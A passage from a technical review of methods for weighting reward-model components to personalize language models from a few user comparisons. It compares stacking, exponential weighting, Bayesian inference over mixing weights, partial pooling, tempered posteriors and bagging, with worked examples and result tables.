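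In return, the hybrid can avoid the steady losses of a collapsed BMA. In the earlier run of 100 disagreements, 55 of them in head A's favour, the total loss was 85.4 for BMA and 69.3 for equal weights. If online stacking only matched equal weights, the hybrid's total would be at most 70.0. Both layers average the same heads' probabilities, so a system can still store the result as a single set of weights on those heads.

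The hybrid is less useful for a user with ten picks. The extra log 2 could be as much as 0.07 per comparison, nearly the whole difference between stacking and exponential weighting for the 55% user. The hybrid also protects only against choosing the wrong one of the two methods. If equal weights would do better than both, the second layer needs them as a third option, and the extra term becomes log 3. Waxman and colleagues prove the bound for the two-part version, but their results tables do not include the hybrid.

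Clarke suggested first stacking a widely spread list of models, then using the results to narrow the list, and switching to BMA only when the remaining candidates are close to the truth. This isn't possible with one user and a frozen set of heads, because there is too little data to narrow the list and no way to write new candidates near the truth.

### Stacking on reward components

Several reward personalization methods already fit weights to the combined reward. Bose and colleagues fit a new user's weights by maximum likelihood on that user's few comparisons, requiring the weights to be non-negative and sum to one. Barreto and colleagues fit the weights by ordinary logistic regression, using a few dozen ranked pairs to adapt their model to new users. Shenfeld and colleagues also maximize the likelihood, but with a penalty that keeps the weights from becoming extreme. They choose each new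 question to be the one whose answer is hardest to predict because of uncertainty about the weights.

These methods average rewards, so they don't exactly fit Yao and colleagues' definition of stacking. But they share its main advantage, an objective that scores the prediction the system will actually make. We can't tell from their results whether that objective is better than exponential weighting, because the methods also differ in how they build their components.

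A literature search found no experiment comparing stacking with exponential weighting on the same reward heads. The closest is the earlier comparison in which HyRe beat weights from convex optimization. That comparison measured accuracy, on which the two methods often agree, and did not report log loss.

A direct test would take little compute, since both methods need only the heads' scores on each pair. Researchers could fit the weights to a user's first 5, 10 and 20 picks and measure log loss on the rest, with equal weights as a baseline. The test would have to include users with mixed tastes, whom MiCRo's test left out.

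## Inferring the mixture itself, with a prior over weights

Minka's reply to Domingos included a remedy. An analyst who thinks that a combination of models is right should treat the combinations as the hypotheses and apply Bayes' rule to them. For reward components, each hypothesis is then a complete set of weights w. If m_ik is component k's margin in favour of the user's i-th pick, the posterior is

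p(w | picks) ∝ p(w) · Π_i σ(Σ_k w_k m_ik).

The product is the Bradley–Terry probability of all the picks under the weighted reward. The usual prior p(w) is a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, which is proportional to Π_k w_k^(s−1). At s = 1, every set of weights is equally likely. A lower s gives more probability to users who care about a few components, and a higher s gives more to users who care about all of them roughly equally.

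Exponential weights are also a posterior, but over components. An exponential weight of 0.9 on verbosity means a 90% probability that the user cares only about verbosity. A posterior over weight vectors describes how much the user cares about each component. As the user makes more picks, this posterior narrows around the best mixture, which can combine several components.

### What the prior does to a 7–3 split

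In the two-head example, with averaged probabilities and a uniform prior, a 7–3 split gives head A a posterior mean weight of 0.72. The 90% interval runs from 0.37 to 0.97, so ten picks are too few to tell whether the user leans towards head A. Even if all ten picks favor head A, the mean rises only to 0.89. For the 7–3 split, exponential weighting gives head A a weight of 0.996 and stacking gives 0.83. Averaging rewards instead of probabilities also gives a posterior mean of 0.72 for that split.

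The answer depends heavily on the Dirichlet parameter s.

| Dirichlet parameter s | Posterior mean weight on head A after 7–3 |
|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.996 |
| 0.2 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.59 |
| very large | 0.50 |

As s approaches 0, the prior puts all its probability on the single components, and the posterior mean becomes the exponential weight under log loss at temperature 1. At the other extreme, the weights stay equal whatever the user picks. Exponential weighting and equal weights are therefore limiting cases of this method, with opposite assumptions about how mixed people's tastes are.

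The next table adds the posterior mean under a uniform prior to the earlier comparison of expected log loss after ten disagreements.

| How often the user sides with head A | Equal weights | Exponential weighting | Stacking | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (head A fits exactly) | 0.693 | 0.510 | 0.521 | 0.549 |
| 70% | 0.693 | 0.663 | 0.645 | 0.638 |
| 55% | 0.693 | 0.824 | 0.740 | 0.709 |

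The posterior mean does 0.039 worse than exponential weighting when one head fits exactly, and 0.115 better for the 55% user. Equal weights still do better than both for that user. If users' true weights were spread evenly between the two heads, no other rule could have a lower average loss, because Bayesian prediction is optimal on average for users drawn from the prior. Real users' weights aren't uniformly distributed, so performance depends heavily on where the prior comes from.

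### Bayesian Pairwise Merging

*The Missing Coefficients*, from September 2026, applies this idea to libraries of 16 to 29 reward components. Shen, Wu and colleagues call the method Bayesian Pairwise Merging (BPM), because they use the inferred weights to merge language models that each specialize in one reward. The inference itself doesn't depend on the merging, and it has four steps:

1. Standardize each reward, and take every component's margin on each pair the user compared.
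2. Divide the margins on each pair by the largest of them in absolute size. The result is the reward contrast d, a list of K numbers between −1 and 1.
3. Assume that the user picks the first response with probability σ(w · d / τ), where w · d is the weighted sum of the contrasts and τ is an unknown temperature that measures how inconsistent the user is.
4. Draw samples of w and τ from the posterior with a standard simulation method (the No-U-Turn Sampler), and use the average of the sampled weights.

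In the earlier example with three responses, margins of +4 and −2 become contrasts of 1 and −0.5. Margins of +0.4 and −0.2 become the same contrasts, so the method treats a slight difference between two responses like a large one. This stops a single pair with huge margins from outweighing the others, but it poorly describes a user who is decisive about large differences and indifferent to small ones.

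The temperature lets the method fit both consistent and erratic users. Its prior has a median of 2, at which a user has only a 62% chance of picking a response that beats the other by the same amount on every component. The prior is wide, though, and its central 95% covers users for whom that chance ranges from 52% to 97%.

In the prior over weights, Shen, Wu and colleagues set s to about 0.20 for summaries of radiology reports, 0.25 for image captions and 0.99 for short stories. They chose these values from how the rewards vary together, without looking at any user's picks. Under the first two priors, a user is expected to care about five or six components, out of 29 and 21 respectively. In an earlier pilot with two simulated users, s = 1 kept the weights closer to uniform and predicted held-out picks less well. They did not try other values on the final libraries.

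Averaging the sampled weights minimizes the expected squared error in the weights and gives uniform weights before any feedback. The most probable single set of weights would be a bad choice here, because a Dirichlet density with s below 1 is infinite at the edges, where some weights are zero.

### What a comparison cannot teach

Some comparisons give no information about some components, no matter how many the user makes. Suppose a user only sees pairs of equally long responses, so the length contrast is always 0. A user with weights of 0.5 on accuracy and 0.5 on length and a temperature of 1 then behaves exactly like one who cares only about accuracy and has a temperature of 2. On a pair with an accuracy contrast of 1, both pick the more accurate response 62% of the time, even though their preferences would differ if length varied.

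The same problem arises when two components always have the same contrast, as for the earlier user who compared only A with C. In their proof of the general result, Shen, Wu and colleagues split the weights into a part that affects the probabilities of the observed picks and a part that does not. Given the first part, the posterior for the second equals the prior. With n comparisons and K components, the first part has at most n of the K − 1 dimensions. Ten comparisons with the 29-component library therefore leave at least 18 of 28 directions without direct evidence.

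A prior is useful here because it supplies a sensible default when many sets of weights maximize the likelihood equally well. Where the comparisons don't determine a weight, its value comes from the prior and isn't evidence of what the user prefers. For example, if a system displays "length: 0.2" to someone who has never compared a long response with a short one, that number is an assumption taken from the prior.

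Estimating the temperature takes different evidence from estimating the weights. If a questionnaire includes only pairs on which two heads disagree, a user who picks head A's choice 55% of the time could be giving the two criteria similar weight, or could care only about head A's criterion and answer very inconsistently. Pairs on which the heads agree can distinguish these cases, because an inconsistent user will sometimes reject the response that both heads prefer.

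Components that are merely similar cause a milder version of the same problem. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, kept the architecture and training data fixed and changed only how they trained the components. On a dataset of forum answers, the components' margins had an average correlation of 0.59 with ordinary training and 0.53 with MiCRo. Penalties that pushed the components apart reduced the average correlation to 0.01.

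They then trained on about 700,000 comparisons and adapted the weights to seven criteria from RPR, using 50 examples for each criterion. All the versions in the table except HyRe use MiCRo's Hedge update to adapt.

| Components | Gain from 50 examples (points) | Accuracy afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HyRe ensemble | 6.0 | 49.5 |
| MiCRo | 9.4 | 53.3 |
| Ordinary mixture | 9.6 | 53.5 |
| Mixture trained to be distinct | 25.8 | 72.1 |

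Five examples were enough for a gain of 14 points with the distinct components, but accuracy on general preferences fell by about one point. Each RPR criterion stands for a user who cares about one thing, which suits specialized components, so the gain for people with mixed tastes may be smaller. On PersonalLLM's simulated users, whose preferences are weighted sums of reward models, the distinct components gained only 2.5 points, while the ordinary mixture and MiCRo each lost nearly one point. Better components seem to matter at least as much as a better rule for weighting them.

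### Stability with little feedback

Shen, Wu and colleagues measured how much the weights depend on which comparisons a user happens to make. They fitted each simulated user's weights to three different samples of that user's picks and added up the absolute differences between the resulting weights. This distance is 0 when two sets of weights are identical and 2 when they have no component in common.

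| Task | Comparisons | BPM | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology summaries | 25 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| | 100 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| | 500 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Image captions | 25 | 0.36 | 1.59 |
| | 100 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| | 500 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Short stories | 25 | 0.09 | 1.40 |
| | 100 | 0.39 | 0.82 |
| | 500 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

With 25 comparisons, maximum likelihood gives almost unrelated weights from one sample to the next on captions and stories. BPM's weights are far steadier, but steadiness doesn't show that a method has learned anything, since weights that always stayed equal would have a distance of exactly 0 between samples. On summaries and stories, BPM's distance is smallest at 10 comparisons (0.07 and 0.04), rises until about 100 and then falls. The low early values mostly reflect weights that have hardly moved from their uniform starting point. The distances at 500 comparisons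 make both methods look steadier than they are, because each user's pool held at most 1,000 comparisons and the samples must overlap a good deal.

A further experiment suggests that staying near equal weights is often right. The researchers blended the maximum-likelihood weights with equal weights and chose the proportions that best predicted held-out picks. At 25 comparisons, the best blend was 100% equal weights for captions and stories, and 70% for summaries. By 100 comparisons, the share of equal weights had fallen to between 20% and 60%. So with 16 or 21 components and 25 comparisons, adding the maximum-likelihood weights did not improve predictions on average. However, steadier weights did not always lead to better output, as judges often preferred the models merged with maximum-likelihood weights.

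### Intervals that mostly repeat the prior

The coverage of 88.9% and 89.2% reported earlier for BPM's nominal 90% intervals was almost mathematically guaranteed, because the simulated users came from BPM's own model and prior. Under those conditions, a correctly calculated 90% posterior interval contains the truth 90% of the time on average, with any number of comparisons, including none. The result mainly confirms that the software works, and it isn't evidence of how well the intervals cover the truth for users whom the model doesn't fit.

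Other methods did poorly even on this test. Intervals from refitting by maximum likelihood to resampled picks contained the true value 53% of the time after 10 comparisons and 62% after 25. Intervals from a Gaussian approximation nearly always contained it, but they were about 17 times as wide as BPM's after 10 comparisons.

Shen, Wu and colleagues then changed the assumptions, using 10, 25 and 100 comparisons. Doubling s in the fitted prior, while still drawing users from the original one, reduced the coverage of the weights to between 71% and 77%. Flipping 5% or 15% of the picks at random hardly changed the coverage. This is weak evidence of robustness to noise, because the intervals were on average still 92% to 100% as wide as the prior's, so the picks had little effect on them in the first place.

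For users with strong tastes, the intervals seem to have nearly always missed the weights that mattered most. The researchers averaged coverage over all the components, and they warn that this can hide misses on the few large weights. For users with a weight of 0.8 on one component, coverage was between 93.6% and 96.6%, apparently better than nominal. Intervals that always missed the large weight and always contained the small ones would give almost the same range, from 93.8% (15/16) with 16 components to 96.6% (28/29) with 29. For users with three weights of 0.3, the same pattern of misses would give 81.3% to 89.7%, and the reported range at the middle temperature is 81.1% to 89.9%.

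More feedback would eventually outweigh the prior, but it would not correct a wrong model. Shen, Wu and colleagues prove that, with enough independent comparisons and sufficiently varied contrasts, BPM's posterior narrows to the weights and temperature with the lowest expected log loss, whether or not they describe the user well. A narrow interval then means the method has found the best available approximation.

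The estimated temperature can also rise because no set of weights fits the user. In the three-response example, someone who always prefers C to A contradicts every possible set of weights. Each time they pick C over A, the estimated temperature rises and the prediction for that pair moves towards 50%. The method therefore treats them as having no firm tastes, when they actually have a firm taste that it can't represent.

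### Partial pooling

With ten comparisons, the prior strongly influences the estimated weights, and a developer with many users can learn the prior from them. Statisticians distinguish three approaches. Complete pooling gives everyone the same weights. No pooling fits each user separately. Partial pooling treats the users' weights as draws from a population whose centre and spread are also unknown, and estimates the population and each user's weights together. A new user's estimated weights start at the population's centre and move away as evidence accumulates. They move faster if earlier users varied more.

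Yao, Vehtari and others later developed Bayesian hierarchical stacking, which lets the stacking weights differ between groups of observations and ties the groups together with a shared prior. To apply it to people, a developer can treat each user as a group. User u has a score a_uk for each component k, and the user's weights are the exponentials of these scores, rescaled to sum to one. The scores for component k come from a normal distribution with mean μ_k and standard deviation σ_k, both learned from all the users. If σ_k is near 0 for every component, everyone gets the same weights, and if it is very large, each user gets ordinary stacking on their own picks.

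Partial pooling helps typical users at the expense of unusual ones. Suppose earlier users mostly sided with head B, so the learned prior for head A's weight is Beta(3, 7), with a mean of 0.3. If a new user sides with head A in seven of ten disagreements, the posterior mean for head A's weight is 0.43, compared with 0.72 under the uniform prior, so the system still predicts that this user will prefer head B's choices. Ten picks out of ten would raise the weight only to 0.56. If the population really has that distribution, these estimates are right on average, because most people with a 7–3 record would be head-B users who had an unusual run of picks, but they are wrong for a user who really does prefer head A.

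Barreto and colleagues give a theoretical reason to collect data from many people. They bound the gap between a reward model's average loss on its training data and its loss on the whole population. With a fixed number of raters, the bound stays above zero even with unlimited comparisons from each. With more raters, it shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of their number. For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each comes from a different person. But one comparison per person would make it hard to learn how individuals differ, so a developer who wants to estimate the spread of tastes needs at least a few from each.

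### Learned components with separate weights

Several personalization methods learn the components from other users but fit each new user's weights with little or no pooling across users. LoRe, the clearest example, fits the weights by maximum likelihood to the new user's choices alone, without estimating the uncertainty in them. A user whose reward lies outside the hull of the components gets the nearest weights inside it, with no indication that the fit is poor.

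The reward-feature model of Barreto and colleagues puts no constraints on the weights. In their tests, each simulated user liked or disliked each of 13 textual features, such as length or the number of adverbs. The model learned its own features from other users' choices. With 32 learned features and 10 examples from each of 500 new users, it predicted about 70% of the new users' choices correctly. Refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model in the same way did no better than not adapting, so the features had to be learned from data that distinguished between raters.

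Negative weights let the model represent unusual dislikes, and in these tests, with at least 32 features, its accuracy hardly depended on how much the users disagreed with one another. But ten examples can't determine 32 free weights. Some set of weights almost always ranks all ten pairs correctly, and scaling those weights up always raises the likelihood. Without a penalty, the size of the weights depends on when the optimizer stops. The ranking can still be good, as the 70% suggests, but the predicted probabilities mean very little.

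Two later papers compared LoRe with a single reward model that ignores who the user is. All figures in the table are for users absent from the training data. The first three rows come from *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026), and the last two from *One Adapts to Any*. PRISM contains real people's choices between chatbot responses, and TL;DR contains people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts.

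| Dataset and source | No personalization (%) | LoRe (%) | The paper's own method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse users (Lee, Kweon and colleagues) | 90.5 | 88.6 | 95.1 |
| PRISM (Lee, Kweon and colleagues) | 60.2 | 59.7 | about 62 |
| TL;DR (Lee, Kweon and colleagues) | 60.4 | 61.0 | about 62 |
| PRISM (*One Adapts to Any*) | 64.2 | 63.1 | 64.9 |
| TL;DR (*One Adapts to Any*) | 68.2 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

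LoRe did worse than a single unpersonalized model in three of the five rows. These tests come from papers proposing competing methods, and several of the gaps are within the variation between runs. Still, LoRe beat the unpersonalized model only on TL;DR, where it had more comparisons from each new user (50 in *One Adapts to Any*). PRISM users have about six conversations each, and only some of those can be used to fit the weights.

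### A learned starting point

*One Adapts to Any* uses Meta Reward Modeling to learn shared starting weights w₀ for new users. The method trains on many users in two nested loops. The inner loop starts from w₀ and takes one gradient step on a small part of a user's comparisons. The outer loop tests the adjusted weights on the rest of that user's comparisons, then updates w₀ and the components so that the single step works better. For a new user, the method takes one or a few gradient steps from w₀.

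Stopping after one step has much the same effect as a prior centred on w₀, so it is an informal kind of partial pooling. The pull towards w₀ seems to be very strong. Both loops use Adam, whose first step changes each weight by about the learning rate, and the inner learning rate is 0.001 on PRISM and 0.005 on TL;DR. A new user's weights therefore barely move from w₀ unless they are tiny to begin with. The model has only two components, and adding more brought no noticeable gain.

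This may explain why the method does at least as well as the single model in these tests, but never much better. With comparable inputs, it gained 0.7 points on PRISM and 1.3 on TL;DR. Without pooling, in a version that trained each user's weights separately, PRISM accuracy for new users fell from 64.9% to 63.1%, the same as LoRe's and below the 64.2% for no personalization.

Meta Reward Modeling does not represent uncertainty about a user's weights, but the outer loop of its training emphasizes unusual users, whose loss is still high after adaptation. On PRISM, this raised accuracy for the worst-served 10% of new users from 37.2% to 37.9%, which is within the variation between runs. These accuracies are below 50% partly because the worst-served users were selected by their scores on small test sets.

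### Variational Reward Factorization

Lee, Kweon and colleagues designed Variational Reward Factorization (VRF) to keep the uncertainty. A neural network turns each of the user's comparisons into a Gaussian distribution over positions in a shared preference space, and multiplying these gives one Gaussian for the user. Each component also has a Gaussian in this space. The component's weight is proportional to exp(−distance/temperature), where the distance grows with the differences in mean and spread between the user's Gaussian and the component's. A new user needs no optimization because the network produces the weights directly.

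In the table above, VRF had the highest accuracy on all three datasets in its own paper. On PersonalLLM, it beat the single model by 4.6 points. Users in that dataset cluster around individual reward models, and VRF can learn where the clusters are from earlier users. On PRISM, its lead over PAL, the next best method, was largest, at 1.9 points, when each new user supplied only one comparison.

It is less clear that VRF measures uncertainty well. When Gaussians are multiplied, the variance of the result depends only on their variances, not on how far apart their means are. Two comparisons that point to −3 and +3, each with a variance of 1, give a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5, the same result as two comparisons with that variance that both point to 0. A user who contradicts themselves therefore looks as certain as a consistent one, unless the network gave each comparison a wide distribution.

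The user's Gaussian then produces one set of weights rather than a range. VRF's prediction includes a second measure of uncertainty, the weighted variance v of the components' margins. VRF divides the average margin by √(1 + πv/8). For equal weights and margins of +4 and −2, the average is 1 and v is 9, so the probability is 0.62, between the 0.73 from averaging rewards and the 0.55 from averaging probabilities.

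If all the weight is on one component, v is 0 and the method makes no adjustment, even if the weights come from a single comparison. But a user with a well-established taste for equal parts of two components gets a large adjustment. So v measures disagreement among the components the user seems to like, not doubt about the user. Training with this adjustment did help. Using the ordinary loss instead lowered accuracy on PersonalLLM from 95.3% to 92.6%.

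The calibration results are mixed. On PRISM, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 8.4 points for the single unpersonalized model to 2.7 for VRF. On the larger TL;DR setting, it rose slightly, from 11.6 to 12.2, and VRF's log loss there was 0.720, worse than the 0.693 from always answering 50%. Lee, Kweon and colleagues compared VRF's calibration only with that model, so we can't separate the benefit of modelling uncertainty from that of personalizing at all. Unusual users also remain a problem because the weights depend only on relative distances, so someone far from every component still gets ordinary-looking weights.

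### Choosing the questions

A measure of uncertainty also helps decide what to ask next, and Shenfeld and colleagues build their method, PReF, around this. PReF learns the components from other users. Its penalty on the squared size of a new user's weights is equivalent to a Gaussian prior centred on zero, so its starting estimate for a new user is no preferences at all, rather than the average user's preferences.

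After each answer, PReF calculates a matrix H that adds up how much the past comparisons have revealed in each direction:

H = Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i) d_i d_iᵀ + βI.

Here d_i is the list of the components' margins on pair i, p_i is the predicted probability of the pick, β is the strength of the penalty and I is the identity matrix. The inverse of H is approximately the covariance of the posterior over the weights. The most informative question is one whose margins point in the direction where H is smallest, because the weights are most uncertain there. PReF then has a language model write two responses that differ in that direction.

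On PRISM data with simulated annotators, 15 questions chosen this way performed as well as more than 40 random ones. Choosing pairs made little difference in HyRe's tests, but HyRe chose from a fixed set and used the answers to weight single heads, while PReF writes new pairs for the purpose and has only a few weights to learn. In PReF's tests with 40 comparisons per user, using more than six components helped little.

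Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers, using components learned from simulated users. Each volunteer made 15 comparisons for learning and another 15 for evaluation, the latter between GPT-4o's default response and a version adapted to the volunteer. The volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This is rare evidence from real people with a realistic amount of feedback. But the test didn't compare these responses with ones adapted to other people, so some of the gain may come from changes that most people would like.

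PReF uses its uncertainty only to choose questions and computes the final reward from a single set of weights. The radius of its theoretical confidence region grows exponentially with the number of components, so the region is too loose to serve as an interval. Like the reward-feature model, PReF allows negative weights, so it can represent some tastes outside the hull. But with little pooling, it can do badly on fixed data. In the PersonalLLM tests by Lee, Kweon and colleagues, it scored 94.4% on users from the training data but only 81.1% on new ones, compared with 90.5% without personalization.

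When no set of weights fits the user, the best-fitting weights depend on which pairs the user compares, as Shen, Wu and colleagues point out about their own method. Active questions can therefore skew the result. Questions that contrast extreme responses lead to the weights that best predict choices between extremes, and these may not be the best weights for the ordinary responses the user will actually receive. Mixing some randomly chosen everyday pairs into the questionnaire would reduce this effect and provide a fairer sample for checking the fit.

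## Slowing or spreading the exponential weights

A developer can keep the exponential formula but slow the rate at which it concentrates weight on one component. A higher temperature weakens the effect of every pick, and bagging averages the weights over many resampled versions of the user's record. With either method, all the weight usually still ends up on the best single component. A newer proposal, the predictively oriented posterior, keeps the penalty term behind Bayes' rule but scores the combined prediction, so it can settle on a mixture.

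### Raising the temperature

In the two-head example with 0–1 loss, the weight on head A depends only on its lead and the temperature τ:

w_A = 1 / (1 + exp(−lead/τ)).

A 7–3 split gives head A a lead of four, and so a weight of 0.98 at temperature 1, 0.88 at temperature 2 and 0.73 at temperature 4. With log loss, the weight falls to 0.73 only at a temperature of 5.5, because each pick moves the log ratio by 1.39 instead of 1.

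At temperature 4, a head needs a lead of 12 before it has over 95% of the weight, so no head can get there within ten comparisons, but it still happens later. For the user who sides with head A 55% of the time, head A has over 95% of the weight in 46% of cases after 100 disagreements and in 93% after 400. The delay has one lasting benefit, which is that fewer users end up with a confident weight on the wrong head. After 100 disagreements, 2% do, compared with 10% at temperature 1.

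The temperature has to grow with the number of comparisons n to stop the collapse. Growth in proportion to n works, because the log ratio then depends on the average difference in loss and settles at a fixed value. If the temperature grows only in proportion to √n, the chance variation in the log ratio stays constant, but the systematic part still increases without limit.

That fixed value may not be the best mixture. Suppose the temperature is 0.4n after n comparisons, so it is 4 after ten. For users who side with head A 55%, 70% and 80% of the time, head A's weight settles at 0.56, 0.73 and 0.82. The best weights for averaged probabilities are 0.58, 0.83 and 1. A faster-growing temperature would lower all three weights further below these values, and a slower-growing one would raise the first user's weight well above 0.58. No single growth rate suits everyone, because the formula uses only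 each head's separate loss. Changing the temperature also doesn't correct for duplicate heads.

### Coarsened posteriors

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, give a reason for a temperature that grows in proportion to n. They suppose that the data are a slightly corrupted version of data that do follow the model. Ordinary Bayesian updating conditions on the observed data exactly. The coarsened posterior conditions only on the ideal data being close to what the analyst observed, where closeness means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence. The analyst doesn't know how large the corruption is, so Miller and Dunson give it an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. The result is approximately an ordinary posterior with a temperature of

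τ = 1 + n/α.

The temperature is near 1 when there is little data. With a lot of data, the posterior is about as concentrated as it would be after α observations, regardless of the actual number.

Miller and Dunson's simplest test uses a coin that should be fair but lands heads 51% of the time because of some flaw in the experiment. Ordinary Bayesian testing eventually rejects fairness. They allowed for errors of about two percentage points, which corresponds to α = 1,250, and the coarsened posterior continued to favour a fair coin. When they raised the rate to 56%, well outside the tolerance, the posterior rejected fairness.

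To use the method, a developer must decide how wrong the components may be. For the 55% user, head A's probabilities have a divergence of 0.16 from the user's choices, so a developer who knew this would set α to 6.3. The temperature after ten comparisons is then 2.6, and under log loss a 7–3 split gives head A a weight of 0.89. In the long run the weight settles at 0.71, which prevents collapse but is still above the correct 0.58. A tolerance of two percentage points would have almost no effect on ten comparisons, since the temperature would be 1.008. Miller and Dunson designed the method for large datasets and small errors, but a personalization system usually has small datasets and large errors. They also acknowledge that the coarsened posterior can be too spread out if the model is better than expected.

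### SafeBayes

SafeBayes chooses the temperature from the data. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, write the method in terms of the learning rate, which is the inverse of the temperature. It works as follows:

1. List some candidate learning rates, starting at 1 and decreasing by a constant factor.
2. For each rate, go through the observations in order. Before each one, calculate the posterior from the earlier observations.
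3. Record the average loss on the next observation across the candidates, weighted by that posterior.
4. Choose the rate with the lowest total, taking the largest if there is a tie.

The third step averages the candidates' losses, whereas ordinary Bayesian tuning takes the loss of their averaged prediction. Grünwald and van Ommen tried ordinary Bayesian tuning first and found that it chose rates near 1 and didn't improve predictions.

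Their test was a regression in which about half the observations lay exactly on the true line and the rest were noisy, but the model assumed equal noise everywhere. With 100 observations and polynomials of degree up to 50, ordinary Bayesian averaging overfitted badly. SafeBayes chose a learning rate of about 0.4 (a temperature of 2.5) and predicted well. Across their experiments, it did much better than ordinary Bayes when the model was wrong and hardly worse when it was right.

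SafeBayes would often leave the temperature at 1 for reward heads, however. It chooses the temperature using the average of the heads' separate losses, the same linear criterion that pushes all the weight onto one head in MiCRo. For the 55% user, the criterion's expected value on the next disagreement is 0.986 minus 0.139 times the average weight on head A. After ten disagreements, that average weight is 0.62 under log loss at temperature 1 and 0.56 at temperature 5.5, so the criterion favours the lower temperature on average, even though that temperature makes the combined prediction worse. SafeBayes corrects a posterior that fails to find the best single candidate. Here the posterior eventually finds that candidate, but a mixture would be better.

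Grünwald and van Ommen also describe a variant that scores the prediction made from the posterior's average parameters. Applied to reward heads, it would score the averaged reward, which is what a personalization system uses. It could favour a high temperature for the 55% user, but it would still need enough picks to distinguish between temperatures.

### Five comparisons cannot set the temperature

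Choosing each user's temperature by leave-one-out prediction always gives an extreme value when there are two heads, averaged probabilities and five disagreements. This method holds out each pick in turn, sets the weights from the others, and keeps the temperature that best predicts the held-out picks.

- After a 3–2 split, the best temperature is infinite, which means equal weights. Holding out a pick for the leading head leaves a 2–2 tie, and holding out one for the other head leaves a 3–1 split that points the wrong way. Any movement from equal weights can only lower the score.
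- After a 4–1 or 5–0 split, the best temperature is zero, which puts all the weight on the leading head.

A 3–2 split in either direction occurs for 61% of users who side with head A 55% of the time and for 26% of users whom head A fits exactly. The chosen temperature is therefore weak evidence of which kind of user the system is serving, and a single pick moves it from one extreme to the other.

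McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, where they estimated the mean of a normal distribution on 1,000 simulated datasets. In small samples, leave-one-out cross-validation mostly led to ignoring either the data or the prior.

Choosing the temperature doesn't become much more useful with larger samples. McLatchie and colleagues prove that once a posterior has concentrated, every temperature within a fixed range gives almost the same predictions, whether or not the model is right. So once the weights on reward heads have collapsed onto one head, the system predicts with that head at any fixed temperature. For a posterior over mixing weights, the temperature matters mainly for users with little feedback, though in McLatchie and colleagues' yes-or-no example it still affected predictions in some datasets of 100 observations.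 *Practical calibration of the temperature parameter in Gibbs posteriors* (2020) points out that even when ordinary updating reaches the right answer, another temperature may reach it faster.

When a user has made too few comparisons to set the temperature, a developer can choose it using data from earlier users. For each candidate temperature, the developer sets every earlier user's weights from their first ten picks and calculates the loss on their later picks. The developer then chooses the temperature with the lowest average loss across users. The best temperature changes as picks accumulate, so records of other lengths need their own calculation.

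The table shows the results this would give in the two-head example, measured as expected log loss on a new disagreement after ten earlier ones. The calculation uses 0–1 loss to set the weights and averages the heads' probabilities.

| Temperature | Sides with head A 80% of the time | 70% | 55% | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.511 | 0.657 | 0.802 | 0.657 |
| 2 | 0.517 | 0.641 | 0.749 | 0.636 |
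| 4 | 0.544 | 0.637 | 0.711 | 0.631 |
| 8 | 0.591 | 0.651 | 0.697 | 0.646 |

Temperature 4 is the best of these for a population with equal numbers of each kind of user. A developer who set the temperature to match how often users contradict their best head would choose 1.3, since that rate averages 32% across the three groups. This would be right if every user followed one head and sometimes erred, but users with mixed tastes need a higher temperature.

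At temperature 4, the losses are within 0.005 of those from the posterior mean over mixing weights with a uniform prior. So after ten comparisons, a well-chosen temperature can work nearly as well as inferring the mixture, at least with two heads. Inferring the mixture does better with more comparisons, when the tempered weights collapse and the posterior over mixtures doesn't. A shared temperature is also a compromise, since the best value is 1 or lower for the consistent users and at least 8 for the 55% group.

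### Bagging the weights

Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, is a general way to stabilize an estimate by averaging it over resampled data. Applied to Bayesian model probabilities, it is known as BayesBag. Huggins and Miller recommend it for the instability they analysed, and the algorithm is short:

1. From the user's N comparisons, draw M at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
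2. Calculate the exponential weights from this resample.
3. Repeat about 100 times and average the weights.

Suppose the user's choices agreed with head A in seven of ten comparisons. Each draw in a resample then has a 70% chance of being one of those seven.

| Picks for head A in a resample of ten | Share of resamples | Weight on head A, 0–1 loss |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 38% | at least 0.998 |
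| 7 | 27% | 0.982 |
| 6 | 20% | 0.881 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.500 |
| 4 or fewer | 5% | at most 0.119 |

Bagging lowers the average weight from 0.98 to 0.88, and from 0.996 to 0.89 under log loss. Smaller resamples spread the weights further. With six comparisons in each, the averages are 0.80 and 0.82, respectively.

Bagging can only use variation in the record. If the user's first three picks all favour head A, every resample of three is the same, and head A keeps its log-loss weight of 0.985. Among users who side with head A in 55% of disagreements, about 26% have a unanimous record after three disagreements, and a third of those records favour head B. A higher temperature or a prior over mixtures helps in this case.

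When two models are nearly tied and the ordinary posterior gives one of them nearly all the weight, Huggins and Miller prove that the bagged weight on the better model approaches

Φ(√c · W), where W is a normal random variable whose mean is the effect size η and whose variance is 1,

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and c is the limit of M/N. In an exact tie with resamples as large as the original data, the bagged weight is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. This is far better than jumping arbitrarily to 0 or 1, but one of the models still gets a weight above 0.95 in one case out of ten. If the ratio of resample size to data size goes to zero, but not too quickly, the weight approaches one half, as most people would expect from a tie.

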